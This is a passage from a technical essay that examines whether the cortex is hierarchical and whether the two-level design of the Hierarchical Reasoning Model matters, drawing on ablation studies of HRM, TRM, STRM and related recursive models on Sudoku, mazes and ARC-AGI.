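2. Fit a linear translation from the activity of one brain region to the activity of that layer.
3. Take brain activity for images left out of the fitting, translate it, insert it at that layer, and let the rest of the network classify it without seeing the picture.

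Sexton and Love repeated this for many pairs of regions and layers, using data from two human fMRI studies and one macaque electrode study. The regions lay along the ventral stream, the route from V1 towards IT that supports object recognition. Every region, even V1, worked best when its activity was put into a late layer. When they analysed the monkey data with the older correlation method, they found the familiar pattern in which early regions match early layers and late regions match late layers, so the difference came from the test and not from unusual recordings.

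Their explanation is that late areas send information about the object's category back to early ones. Most of V4's activity still reflects the details of the image, which would account for the older correlations, but the part that helps to identify the object arrives from IT. The monkey recordings, divided into 10-millisecond steps, fit this account. V4's overall firing began to predict IT's later firing before IT's began to predict V4's, but the order was reversed for information useful to the classifier. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a related pattern, in which the same neurons appear to carry more abstract information over time after an image appears.

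The fMRI data may be too coarse to supply the detail that an early layer needs. Sexton and Love showed that the test isn't inherently biased against early layers, because a compressed version of the images worked best at the earliest layers. They also argue that anyone who claims a correspondence needs data good enough to demonstrate it. That is fair, but a failure at an early layer may still be due to the recording rather than the brain region. The experiment is therefore better evidence that early areas contain information about categories than that they differ from early layers.

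A brain-like order of layers doesn't seem to make a network better at recognising images. In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the layers of 29 trained networks followed the order of human visual areas. Networks with higher scores tended to recognise images less well. The networks differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that a brain-like order makes networks worse at this.

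### The shallow brain and the heterarchy

In 2023 Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru questioned whether the brain is best described as a hierarchy of many levels and proposed the shallow-brain hypothesis. They pointed out that cortical areas at every level exchange signals directly with structures beneath the cortex, such as the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. On their account, the brain combines hierarchical processing in the cortex with a massively parallel process involving these structures, so it depends less on long sequences of steps than deep neural networks do.

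Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, call the cortex a heterarchy, a mixture of hierarchical and non-hierarchical connections. V2 receives input from the eye through the thalamus as well as through V1, so the two areas can work in parallel. As far as anyone knows, every part of the cortex also sends signals to structures that control movement, which would not be expected of a purely sensory lower level. The primary areas for sight, hearing and touch are even harder to rank, because the connections between them resemble descending connections in both directions. The layer rules would therefore put each area above the other.

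Hawkins and colleagues keep the ascending and descending connections but give them a new role. In their theory, each cortical column learns models of whole objects, and hierarchical connections link an object to the smaller objects it contains. The anatomical evidence for a mixture of connections is much stronger than the evidence for this role, which remains a proposal. The theory also relies on the column as a repeated computational unit, and Haueis and Margulies judged that the concept of the column failed in this role.

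Defenders of the standard hierarchy can accept much of this anatomy. Felleman and Van Essen stated in 1991 that signals in a hierarchy can travel in both directions, skip levels and follow parallel channels. Shortcuts and parallel inputs are therefore compatible with their ranking, and are evidence only against a strict chain, which they had already rejected. Even *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, which emphasises parallel processing, finds "little doubt of a hierarchical chain in anatomical connections" from the thalamus through V1 to later visual areas.

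*What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* reports that Felleman, writing later with Hegdé, considered the anatomical hierarchy clear-cut only in the earlier visual areas, up to V4 and MT. They also warned that an anatomical hierarchy doesn't mean that visual processing is hierarchical.

Hilgetag and Goulas offer a reason why the connections are so regular even though the levels are uncertain. The density of cells and the distinctness of the layers change gradually across the cortex, and the difference between two areas in these features predicts the layers in which their connections begin. If so, the order of the areas is real, but the levels are a by-product of a gradient. People may then disagree about where to divide the gradient into ten levels and still agree about which areas are higher.

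### What an ordering can organise

A ranking of 32 areas summarises the directions of more than 300 connections with only six violations, while a shuffled ranking would get roughly half of the directions wrong. The ranking therefore has interpretive value when compared with scrambled labels. Any of the 150,000 best orderings would serve this purpose equally well, because they all have the same number of violations.

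An ordering also makes exceptions visible. Felleman and Van Essen could list the connections that contradicted their scheme and recommend that anatomists re-examine them. Sexton and Love's finding is likewise surprising only because the standard hierarchy led people to expect early areas to match early layers. Their comparison of V4 with IT didn't depend on an arbitrary choice of levels, since direct ascending connections put IT above V4.

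The choice of ordering matters when researchers treat an area's level as a measurement. If they plot some property of brain areas against rank, as *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* does for the mouse cortex, they need to know whether the trend would hold under another ordering that fits the anatomy equally well.

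## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a hierarchy modelled on the cortex

In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues introduced HRM in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, and at Tsinghua University.

The design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is based on three ideas from neuroscience. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower areas do. Brain rhythms run at different speeds, from slow theta waves (4–8 Hz) to fast gamma waves (30–100 Hz). Feedback connections let the brain refine the same internal representation repeatedly.

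HRM was designed to give a small model more steps of computation. A standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. When Wang and colleagues trained transformers on hard Sudokus, adding layers helped but widening them didn't, and even very deep transformers fell well short. HRM gets its depth by reusing the same layers. It has about 27 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and it learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples.

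### Two states and their schedule

HRM keeps a low-level state, z_L, and a high-level state, z_H. Two networks, f_L and f_H, update them:

```
z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)     at every step
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)        after every T steps
```

Here x is the puzzle after an input network has converted it into numbers. A cycle consists of T low-level steps followed by one high-level update, and a forward pass consists of N cycles. An output network then computes the answer from z_H alone.

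In the published setting, which Rodrigues and Kang also used, N and T are both 2. The table traces one pass with these values. The last column gives a numerical example by replacing the networks with the sums from the two-line program. In this example, z_L is `worker` and z_H is `planner`, both start at 0, and the clue is 1.

| Moment | State that changes | What goes into the update | Value with sums |
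|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | z_L | Starting z_L, starting z_H, puzzle | 1 |
| Step 2 | z_L | z_L from step 1, starting z_H, puzzle | 2 |
| End of cycle 1 | z_H | Starting z_H, z_L from step 2 | 2 |
| Step 3 | z_L | z_L from step 2, z_H from cycle 1, puzzle | 5 |
| Step 4 | z_L | z_L from step 3, z_H from cycle 1, puzzle | 8 |
| End of cycle 2 | z_H | z_H from cycle 1, z_L from step 4 | 10 |

The output network receives only the final 10. The pass contains six updates, and each module is a four-layer transformer, so the puzzle goes through 24 layers. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters has eight layers and uses each once.

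The two modules have identical architectures and dimensions and differ only in their weights, so nothing in the design of f_H itself suits it to planning. The levels differ in how they are wired together: z_H changes half as often as z_L, only f_L receives the puzzle directly, and only z_H feeds the output. If the high-level module plans, it must have learned to do so from its position in this arrangement.

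### The outer refinement loop

HRM can repeat the whole pass, starting each time from the final states of the previous one. Wang and colleagues call each pass a segment and allow up to 16 of them, or 384 layers of computation in total. After each segment, a small extra output computed from z_H estimates whether the model should stop or continue. In practice this estimate matters mainly during training. Ge, Liao and Poggio point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) that the released code almost always runs every segment during testing, and they found that doing so gave the best results.

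During training, the model produces a full answer after every segment, and the training procedure adjusts its weights each time without propagating the error back into earlier segments. The model therefore learns to reach the right answer from whatever state the previous segment left.

Within a segment, the corrections pass only through the last update of each module, shown in the last two rows of the table. The standard method, backpropagation through time, would trace all six updates and store every intermediate state. Wang and colleagues justify their shortcut by assuming that the states settle to a fixed point. If the state were a single number, the exact correction at that point would contain the factor 1/(1 − J), where J is the fraction of a small disturbance that survives one update. This factor equals 1 + J + J² + …, and HRM keeps only the 1. The shortcut is nearly right when J is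 0.1 and the exact factor is 1.11, but it supplies half the exact factor of 2 when J is 0.5.

The same assumption lies behind what Wang and colleagues call hierarchical convergence. The low-level state is supposed to settle during a cycle, until a high-level update gives it a new context and it starts to settle towards a different state. They plotted how much each state changed from step to step. In an ordinary recurrent network the changes soon shrank towards zero, while in HRM the changes in the low-level state spiked after each high-level update. The plot is good evidence that HRM keeps computing for longer, but weaker evidence that the low level completes one computation before starting the next, since z_L has only two steps in which to settle in the published setting.

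### Claims about planning

Wang and colleagues attribute "slow, abstract planning" to the high-level module and "rapid, detailed computations" to the low-level module, which goes well beyond describing their schedule. They are more careful in a footnote, where they describe "high-level" and "low-level" as conceptual abstractions that don't map directly to specific brain-wave frequencies. They thus give up a literal match with theta and gamma rhythms but keep the claim about planning.

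To see how the model reaches its answers, Wang and colleagues decoded a provisional solution at every step. In mazes, HRM seemed to explore several paths at once and then drop the blocked ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to try digits and backtrack from dead ends. But they produced each provisional solution by passing the states of both levels through the high-level module and the output network. The solutions therefore show the progress of the whole model and can't show whether one level plans while the other carries out the plan. Wang and colleagues say that a definitive account of the algorithm is beyond the scope of their work.

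Their main evidence for a learned difference between the levels is a comparison with the brain.

### Counting dimensions

The dimensionality of a group of neurons' activity is the number of independent ways in which it varies. If all the neurons' activity rises and falls together, a single number describes it, however many neurons there are. Some neuroscientists think that brain areas involved in complex and varied tasks need higher-dimensional activity.

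The participation ratio (PR) estimates the number of dimensions. Researchers record many states of a system, compute how its units vary together (the covariance matrix), and extract the matrix's eigenvalues, written λ. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two systems with four eigenvalues each can have the same total variation, 12, but different PRs. If the eigenvalues are 3, 3, 3 and 3, the PR is 144/36 = 4, so all four dimensions count fully. If they are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the PR is 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

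A high PR doesn't necessarily indicate elaborate computation, because the formula doesn't distinguish it from activity that is merely varied. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* reports a higher PR in one region of the rat brain than in another, and links the difference to neurons whose activity varied more independently, as a model with independent noise would predict.

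Wang and colleagues computed the PR of both HRM states while the model worked through 100 different Sudokus. They did the same for an untrained copy with random weights.

| | z_H | z_L | z_H divided by z_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.75 | 42.09 | 0.97 |
| Trained | 89.95 | 30.22 | 2.98 |

Training more than doubled the PR of z_H and reduced that of z_L by over a quarter. In the trained model, the PR of z_H also rose as the number of puzzles included increased from 10 to 100, while that of z_L stayed about the same. Neither rose in the untrained model.

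For the mouse cortex, Wang and colleagues give a ratio of about 2.25 between high and low areas. They call this a close match to HRM's 2.98 and conclude that HRM has discovered an organisational principle of the brain, which might explain its success. They also stress that the evidence is correlational. Training changes more than the dimensionality of z_H, so comparing trained and untrained networks can't show that a high-dimensional z_H causes HRM to solve the puzzles. One could test this by restricting the dimensions of z_H and checking whether the model gets worse, but Wang and colleagues warn that the restriction might disrupt training in other ways, which would make the result hard to interpret.

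### The mouse measurements

The mouse data come from the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of animals turning a wheel to centre an image. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, sorted moments of this task into 16 conditions by combining four two-way distinctions: whether the image was on the left or right, whether its contrast was high or low, whether the mouse was moving its whiskers, and which side the image was currently more likely to appear on. They averaged each neuron's firing in each condition, then computed the PR of the 16 averages for each area. The PR ranged from about 2 to about 5, and primary sensory areas were typically at the low end. It rose with an area's position in the cortical hierarchy, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Wang and colleagues show a correlation of 0.79, from a later version of the study.

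The positions came from an earlier ranking based on the direction of connections. The trend would probably hold if that ranking changed modestly, because it depends on a broad contrast between sensory and cognitive areas rather than on exact ranks.

The inference from mice to HRM is much weaker. The mouse figures come from sixteen averages, which can span at most 15 dimensions, and all of them come from one simple task. HRM's figures come from the states it passed through on 100 puzzles. The PR of z_H grows with the number of puzzles and that of z_L does not, so the ratio grows as well. With fewer puzzles it would have been smaller than 2.98, so its closeness to 2.25 depends partly on using 100. The direction of the difference is also weak evidence. Posani and colleagues found a trend across many areas, but HRM has only two modules, so the expected one would have the higher PR half the time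 by chance.

Other studies suggest that the brain has no fixed rule of this kind. In *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, Von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues found the opposite trend in monkeys sorting images into categories, with dimensionality falling from sensory to frontal areas. They suggested that dimensionality in the higher areas may be specific to the current task. *Predictions enable top-down pattern separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy* reports that the top face-recognition area in macaques had the highest PR when faces appeared without context, but that the PR of the lower areas rose when the monkeys could predict which face was coming.

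Even in the mouse data, the trend depends on the measure. The conditions can be divided into two groups in many ways, and Posani and colleagues also tested how many of these divisions a simple linear classifier could learn from an area's activity. By this measure, every area scored above 90% of the maximum. The first version of the paper had "always high-dimensional" in its title, which the version published in Nature in 2026 replaced with "highly separable". Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior authors, argued against picturing the brain as clockwork in which each part has one precise job that "we can attach a label to" in the Zuckerman Institute's announcement at Columbia, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Fusi was talking about single neurons, not whole areas, but the study is still an odd basis for dividing a model into a planner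 and a worker.

### Planning or storing the answer

There is a simpler explanation for the high PR of z_H. The output network reads the answer from z_H, and the model is trained to give a full answer after every segment, so z_H has to hold a different completed grid for each puzzle. It may vary more than z_L because the answers vary. Jolicoeur-Martineau's renaming of z_H as the proposed answer fits this explanation, as does Rodrigues and Kang's finding that z_H carries the evolving solution in Sudoku.

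A state that did no planning and only stored finished grids would have a high PR that rises with the number of puzzles. If 100 puzzles have unrelated answers, their stored grids are points about equally far apart, so the variation spreads evenly over 99 directions and the PR is about 99. With 10 puzzles it is about 9. This calculation doesn't predict HRM's 89.95, because HRM's figures also include half-finished states. An untrained network has no answers to store, so its PR would not show the rise. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in z_H, with a high PR that rose with the number of puzzles in the trained network but not in the untrained one.

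Their untrained control shows that the architecture doesn't produce the difference without learning, but training may still fill z_H with answers because the designers connected the output there.

Rodrigues and Kang averaged z_H over all 81 squares of the Sudoku grid and found that two directions accounted for 57% of the variation across 200 puzzles. This limits the PR to about 6.2, whatever the remaining eigenvalues are. Averaging over squares removes most of the information about which digit goes where, since every completed Sudoku contains each digit nine times. The drop in PR from about 90 to about 6 or less therefore suggests that most of the dimensions encode the contents of particular squares. But it isn't decisive, because a plan could also concern particular squares, and Rodrigues and Kang used a different trained version of the model. In mazes, the same kind of analysis gives two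 directions with 70.6% and 17.7% of the variation, which limits the PR to about 1.9, so high dimensionality is evidently not a general property of this design.

The storage account explains z_L less well. The clues, like the answers, differ from puzzle to puzzle, and f_L receives them at every step, so one might expect the PR of z_L to rise with the number of puzzles too. z_L also contains information about the answer. Rodrigues and Kang's probes predicted whether a square was correct about as well from z_L (83.3%) as from z_H (82.5%). Something beyond the storage of answers seems to keep z_L's variation within fewer dimensions.

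Sudoku allows a direct test of the two readings. A researcher can delete different digits from one completed grid to make many puzzles that share a solution but require different chains of reasoning. If z_H mainly stores the answer, its PR at the end of solving should collapse across these puzzles, whereas much of the variation should remain if z_H holds a strategy suited to each puzzle.

### Removing the hierarchy from the ARC-AGI model

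The hierarchy might still improve the model's answers, whatever z_H contains. Wang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored more than twice as high as a transformer of the same size, but they attribute the gain to two changes made together, the hierarchy and the outer loop with its learned stopping rule.

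In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported experiments that tested the effect of HRM's two modules separately from the rest of the system. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, compared with the 41% its designers had reported on public tasks. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept everything else, including the outer loop. This flat version came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally with a single outer loop. HRM outperformed the transformer with more loops, but the gap narrowed as the number of loops increased further.

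The outer loop had a much larger effect. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Wang and colleagues had obtained roughly the same doubling from the hierarchy and the loop combined.

The flat transformer baseline had the same number of parameters as HRM but did less computation. ARC Prize also did not tune its settings, while HRM ran with the settings its designers had chosen for it. Both differences favour HRM, so the 5-point difference may well overstate what the hierarchy contributes on this benchmark.

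ARC Prize suggests that HRM's extra computation explains part of the gap, with diminishing returns as the number of loops grows. That would explain why the gap narrows at high numbers of loops, but not why the models tie at one loop, where HRM also did more computation. HRM's score fell when the researchers either increased or decreased the number of high-level or low-level steps from two, so more computation didn't always help. The schedule therefore affects performance, but this doesn't show that HRM is better than a simpler design.

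The loop mattered more for training than for use. A model trained with up to 16 loops but run with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one loop. Ge and colleagues offer an explanation by comparing HRM with diffusion models, the systems behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one, and HRM learns to recover the answer from its own half-finished state. Training from many such starting points could improve the weights even when the model runs only one loop, and it doesn't require dividing the model into levels.

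Parts of the system unrelated to its levels also contributed. When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives the input grid and a code identifying the task, but not the task's example pairs, so it must have learned during training which transformation belongs to that code. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Most of the score therefore came from learning the same tasks it was tested on. Training on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles also helped a great deal, although 300 copies of each task worked nearly as well as the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used.

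### Keeping only the low-level module

Ge and colleagues at MIT removed the high-level module. To keep the model the same size, they expanded the low-level module from four layers to eight and let it update a single state at every step. They describe the result as equivalent to a plain eight-layer transformer inside HRM's training procedure. This model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

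As in ARC Prize's comparison, the flat model did less computation than HRM, but this time it didn't fall behind. Unequal computation can't explain why the hierarchy showed no advantage, since the inequality should, if anything, have helped HRM. The evidence is thinner than ARC Prize's in one respect, because Ge and colleagues present only training curves, without a table of final scores or a measure of how much the curves would vary between training runs. Without those, "slightly better" is best read as "about the same".

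Ge and colleagues conclude that the high-level module "does not significantly contribute to overall performance". But a trained HRM still depends on that module's state, z_H, because z_H is the only input to the output network.

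## Renaming and removing the two levels

In October 2025, two months after ARC Prize's analysis, Jolicoeur-Martineau published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a model related to HRM with about 5 million parameters to HRM's 27 million. On Sudoku-Extreme, the set of very hard Sudokus that HRM's designers introduced, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles and HRM solved 55.0%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also renamed the two states, changing z_H to y (the current answer) and z_L to z (the reasoning).

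The new names did not affect the score, and TRM still has two states that change at different speeds. But because the new names and the new score arrived together, readers could easily conclude that dropping the hierarchy had improved the model.

### From planner to current answer

The new names imply a different claim about what the states do, one that is easier to check than the claim about planning. If z_H holds the current answer, the output network should be able to turn it into a filled-in grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried this with both states on a Sudoku. The answer state, y, decoded to the solution, while the reasoning state, z, decoded to unrelated digits. This is better evidence about y than about z, because the output network was trained to read only y and could miss an answer that z holds in another format. Rodrigues and Kang's probes also found information about the answer in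 both of HRM's states.

In *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) agree that y holds the answer because the output network reads only y. They also interpret each round of updates as a "policy improvement" step, a term from reinforcement learning for a step that turns one set of probabilities into a better one. Decoding y before and after a round gives two sets of probabilities for the digits in each square. The round has helped if it raised the log-probability of the right digit by more than the average increase for the other digits.

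This interpretation led to a new way of training the model. TRM is trained to produce the complete answer after every pass. Asadulaev and colleagues instead used six successive targets, each a less corrupted copy of the answer than the one before. On ARC-AGI-1 their model scored 40.0% with 18 calls to the network, about the same as their copy of TRM, which scored 40.4% with 336 calls. On Sudoku their model matched TRM's final score but learned more slowly. Partly corrupted answers make more sense as targets if the state holds an answer than if it holds a plan, so the relabelling may have made a better algorithm easier to think of.

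### What changed besides the names

In each round, TRM updates z six times and then y once, and it runs three rounds before giving an answer. A single two-layer network makes all 21 updates. Its input includes the puzzle when it updates z but not when it updates y, and this difference determines which update it performs. During training, TRM traces errors back through all seven updates of the last round, whereas HRM traces them back through only its last two updates.

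Jolicoeur-Martineau measured what these and other changes contributed by undoing them one at a time.

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% | – |
| HRM's method of learning when to stop | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| No averaging of the weights during training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Four layers, with shorter rounds | 79.5% | 7.9 |
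| Self-attention instead of a simpler mixing layer | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| Two rounds, each with two updates of z | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| Errors traced through the last two updates only | 56.5% | 30.9 |

The losses add up to 79 points, more than twice the total rise of 32.4, so we can't read them as shares of the improvement. The changes evidently depend on one another. The last row still stands out because TRM with HRM's shortcut for tracing errors does hardly better than HRM.

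Extra depth explains much less. TRM passes a puzzle through 42 layers before each answer, and HRM uses 24. When Jolicoeur-Martineau lengthened HRM's pass to 48 layers, its accuracy rose only to 61.6%. The simpler mixing layer helps only on small grids, and a TRM that used it solved none of the mazes. With self-attention instead, TRM still outperformed HRM on mazes (85.3% against 74.5%) and on ARC-AGI-1 (44.6% against 40.3%).

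Every row in the table keeps both states and has one change more often than the other. TRM drops the separate network for each level and the biological interpretation, but it keeps the division into two states, although Jolicoeur-Martineau describes it as having no hierarchy. It also keeps most of the constraints on the states, since only z receives the puzzle and only y feeds the output. The difference in how often the states update is larger in TRM, which updates z six times for each update of y, than in HRM, which updates its low-level state twice for each high-level update.

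The five-point gain from merging the networks is also hard to interpret, because merging them halved the number of parameters. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) compared one shared network with two separate networks of the same total size. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. The separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and on Conway's Game of Life, where the model must predict how a grid of cells evolves under fixed rules. The two designs performed almost equally on an arithmetic task.

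Shakhvalieva and colleagues also trained on all the available Sudokus, not just the 1,000 used to train HRM and TRM. A smaller model is less likely to memorise so few puzzles, so TRM's five points may come more from its size than from sharing a network. Shakhvalieva and colleagues conclude that an explicit hierarchy isn't needed. Their comparison supports this for the networks but not for the states, because both versions keep z_L and z_H and update them on the same schedule.

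### One state, two or seven

If y is an answer and z is reasoning, two is the natural number of states. A model with one state would have to store both in it, and additional states would have no obvious purpose. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested this on Sudoku-Extreme, where the version with two states scored 87.4%, compared with 71.9% for one state and 77.6% for seven.

This seems to contradict the studies in which flat models did as well as HRM, including those by Ge and colleagues and by Rodrigues and Kang. But HRM is much weaker than TRM. Even the one-state version of TRM beat HRM's 55.0% by almost 17 points. A second state may add nothing under HRM's training and a good deal under TRM's, in which case both sets of results are right.

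The code shows that the versions differ in how often their states change as well as in how many states they have. The one-state version no longer has a slow state, because it overwrites its only state at each of the seven updates in a round. The output network reads the result. Jolicoeur-Martineau calls the seven-state version "multi-scale", but its six reasoning states and its answer state all change at the same rate, once per round.

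Neither alternative has one state that changes slowly and is the only source of the output, alongside another that changes faster. So we can't tell from the experiment whether TRM needs two states or only needs its output to come from a state that changes slowly.

### A single state with many speeds

In November 2026 Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, separated these two possibilities. Their model, STRM, has one state, s, and one rule for updating it:

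```
s ← (1 − a) × s + a × f(s + x)
```

Here f is the network, x is the puzzle, and the model rescales s before adding x to it. The state has 512 numbers, called channels, for each square of the puzzle, and each channel has its own fixed rate a. A channel with a rate of 1 keeps only the network's latest output, while a channel with a lower rate keeps a moving average in which recent outputs count most.

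For Sudoku the rates run from 1 down to 1/49 in equal ratios, so a model with only three channels would have rates of 1, 1/7 and 1/49. The slowest channel takes about 34 updates to lose half of what it holds. The network reads all the channels at every update, but the output network reads only the slower half, with rates of 1/7 or less. During training, Glass and colleagues vary the rates at random so that the model can't rely on their exact values.

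Suppose two channels have rates of 1 and 0.1. Both hold 10, and the network gives both the same output at each update.

| Update | Network's output | Fast channel (a = 1) | Slow channel (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.37 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.63 |

The single 0 at the first update erases the fast channel's value but lowers the slow channel's value by only 1. When the network keeps giving 0 from the third update on, the slow channel's value starts to move toward 0. If the output network reads only the slow channel, the network has to give a new value repeatedly to change the answer. The fast channel can meanwhile serve as working memory.

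HRM's schedule is a rough version of the same thing. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, rewrote HRM's two update rules as differential equations. A high-level state that changes once every T steps then becomes, on average, a state that changes continuously at 1/T of the speed. Over a single step this gives

```
z_H ← (1 − 1/T) × z_H + (1/T) × f_H(z_H, z_L)
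```

which has the form of STRM's rule with a = 1/T. In TRM, y changes at one update in seven, so it corresponds roughly to a channel with a rate of 1/7, the fastest that STRM's output network reads in Sudoku.

Glass and colleagues gave STRM the same number of parameters and network calls as TRM. They also improved TRM's training so that it wouldn't perform worse merely because of poor settings.

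| Test | TRM | STRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, best point in training | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, end of training | 77.3% | 91.2% |
| Six kinds of pencil puzzle, best point | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Mazes, best point | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | 8.3% |

The Sudoku and maze figures are averages of two runs. TRM was run only once on pencil puzzles, and its ARC-AGI scores come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper. The difference on ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 test tasks, is less than one task. But these results leave little doubt that a model with one state can match TRM, and it does clearly better on Sudoku.

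They also show how much TRM's results vary. Its two Sudoku runs, which differed only in their random starting point, peaked at 88.4% and 88.1% but ended at 70.0% and 84.6%. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives one score for each version of TRM, so some of the smaller losses in that table could be partly due to chance.

### A slow state as regularisation

Glass and colleagues think the slow state works as regularisation, which is anything in training that makes a model less likely to memorise its examples. If the network's latest output goes straight to the answer, the network can reduce its training error by memorising the 1,000 training Sudokus. A slow state makes this harder by delaying and filtering what reaches the answer.

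To test the parts of their design, they trained versions of STRM with one setting changed.

| Version of STRM | Accuracy on training puzzles | Accuracy on test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| No random variation of the rates | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Output network reads all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| Every channel has a rate of 1/7 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| Every channel has a rate of 1 (no averaging) | 99.3% | 55.0% |

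Without averaging, the model solves almost every training puzzle but barely more than half of the test puzzles. With averaging, it does slightly worse on the training puzzles and far better on the test puzzles. Regularisation should produce this pattern. If averaging had only made the network easier to train, accuracy on the training puzzles should have risen too.

The results also count against Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation that a single state has no room for both an answer and the reasoning behind it. A model without enough room should do poorly on the training puzzles too, but the version without averaging solves 99.3% of them. This argument isn't conclusive, because a model that can't store its intermediate steps might be unable to learn a general method and so memorise the training puzzles instead.

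Dividing the channels into fast and slow matters less than slowness itself. When every channel has a rate of 1/7, the model has no levels, but it still recovers 27 of the 36 points that separate the version without averaging from the complete model. Using a range of speeds adds about nine more. The evidence for reading only the slow channels is weaker, because the two runs that read all the channels scored 83.4% and 90.5%, and the better one slightly outperformed the worse run of the complete model.

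If Glass and colleagues are right, the slow state in these models helps because it changes slowly and because the answer has to pass through it. "Planner" is then a poor description, since a state that does no planning could help in the same way. "Current answer" better describes what y contains, but it also omits the slowness, as does Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation of why two states work best.

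HRM may have performed no worse without its high-level module because its slow state isn't slow enough. That state changes after every second low-level step, a rate of about 1/2. STRM scored 87.1% when its slowest rate was 1/13 and 90.0% when it was 1/75, in one run each, so very slow channels seem to help. Alternatively, HRM's shortcut for tracing errors may have limited the model so much that a better state couldn't improve its performance. This explanation is at least as plausible, because TRM fell to 56.5% with that shortcut even though its y is much slower than HRM's z_H.

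The benefit of slowness should also shrink as the training set grows, because memorising is less of a danger with more puzzles. Shakhvalieva and colleagues offer some indirect support. They damp the low-level state with a learned gate, which sets how much of each proposed change to apply. Trained on the full set of Sudokus, their model scored 97.3% without the gate and 98.4% with it. The gain is small, as the regularisation account would predict, but both versions already had a slow high-level state and normalised their states, which left the gate little to improve. A cleaner test would train STRM with and without averaging on increasingly large sets of puzzles.

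### Flat models on other tasks

People often cite the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) as evidence that hierarchy is unnecessary. URM is a transformer that feeds its output back into itself eight times before each answer. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that URM scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 with a single attempt. When the researchers ran the other models' published code, TRM scored 40.0% and HRM 34.4%.

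Their experiments strongly support reusing layers. Four layers used eight times scored 40.0%, while 32 separate layers, which require the same amount of computation, scored 23.75%. They gained more by mixing information between neighbouring positions and by not tracing errors through the earliest loops. But they never tested whether a second, slower state would help their model. URM also has twice as many layers as TRM and, according to Glass and colleagues, trained for twice as many passes through the data. The results show that a flat model can be strong, but they don't show that two speeds are useless.

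The best evidence for two speeds seems to come from language modelling. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) built a language model with a fast module that runs at every step and a slow one that runs at every third step, and compared it with a Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Both had about 1.2 billion parameters. After 10,000 training steps, the two-speed model had an error of 4.18 nats and the Universal Transformer had an error of 7.58. Nats measure prediction error on a logarithmic scale, and the gap of 3.4 means that the two-speed model typically gave the correct next piece of text about 30 times as much probability.

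Han attributes the gap to the hierarchy because the larger flat models stalled at about 7.6 nats under several training settings. But a smaller flat model, with 474 million parameters, did better, reaching 6.40 nats. Larger language models normally predict text better than smaller ones, so the large flat models may have failed to train properly.

Han's experiments also suggest that the difference in speed isn't the cause. When the slow module ran at every step, like the fast one, the error was 4.08 nats, compared with 4.20 when it ran at every third step. This version made fewer updates in total, so training could trace errors through half of them instead of a sixth, and Han thinks that explains part of the improvement. But with both modules running equally often, the error was still more than three nats lower than the flat model's.

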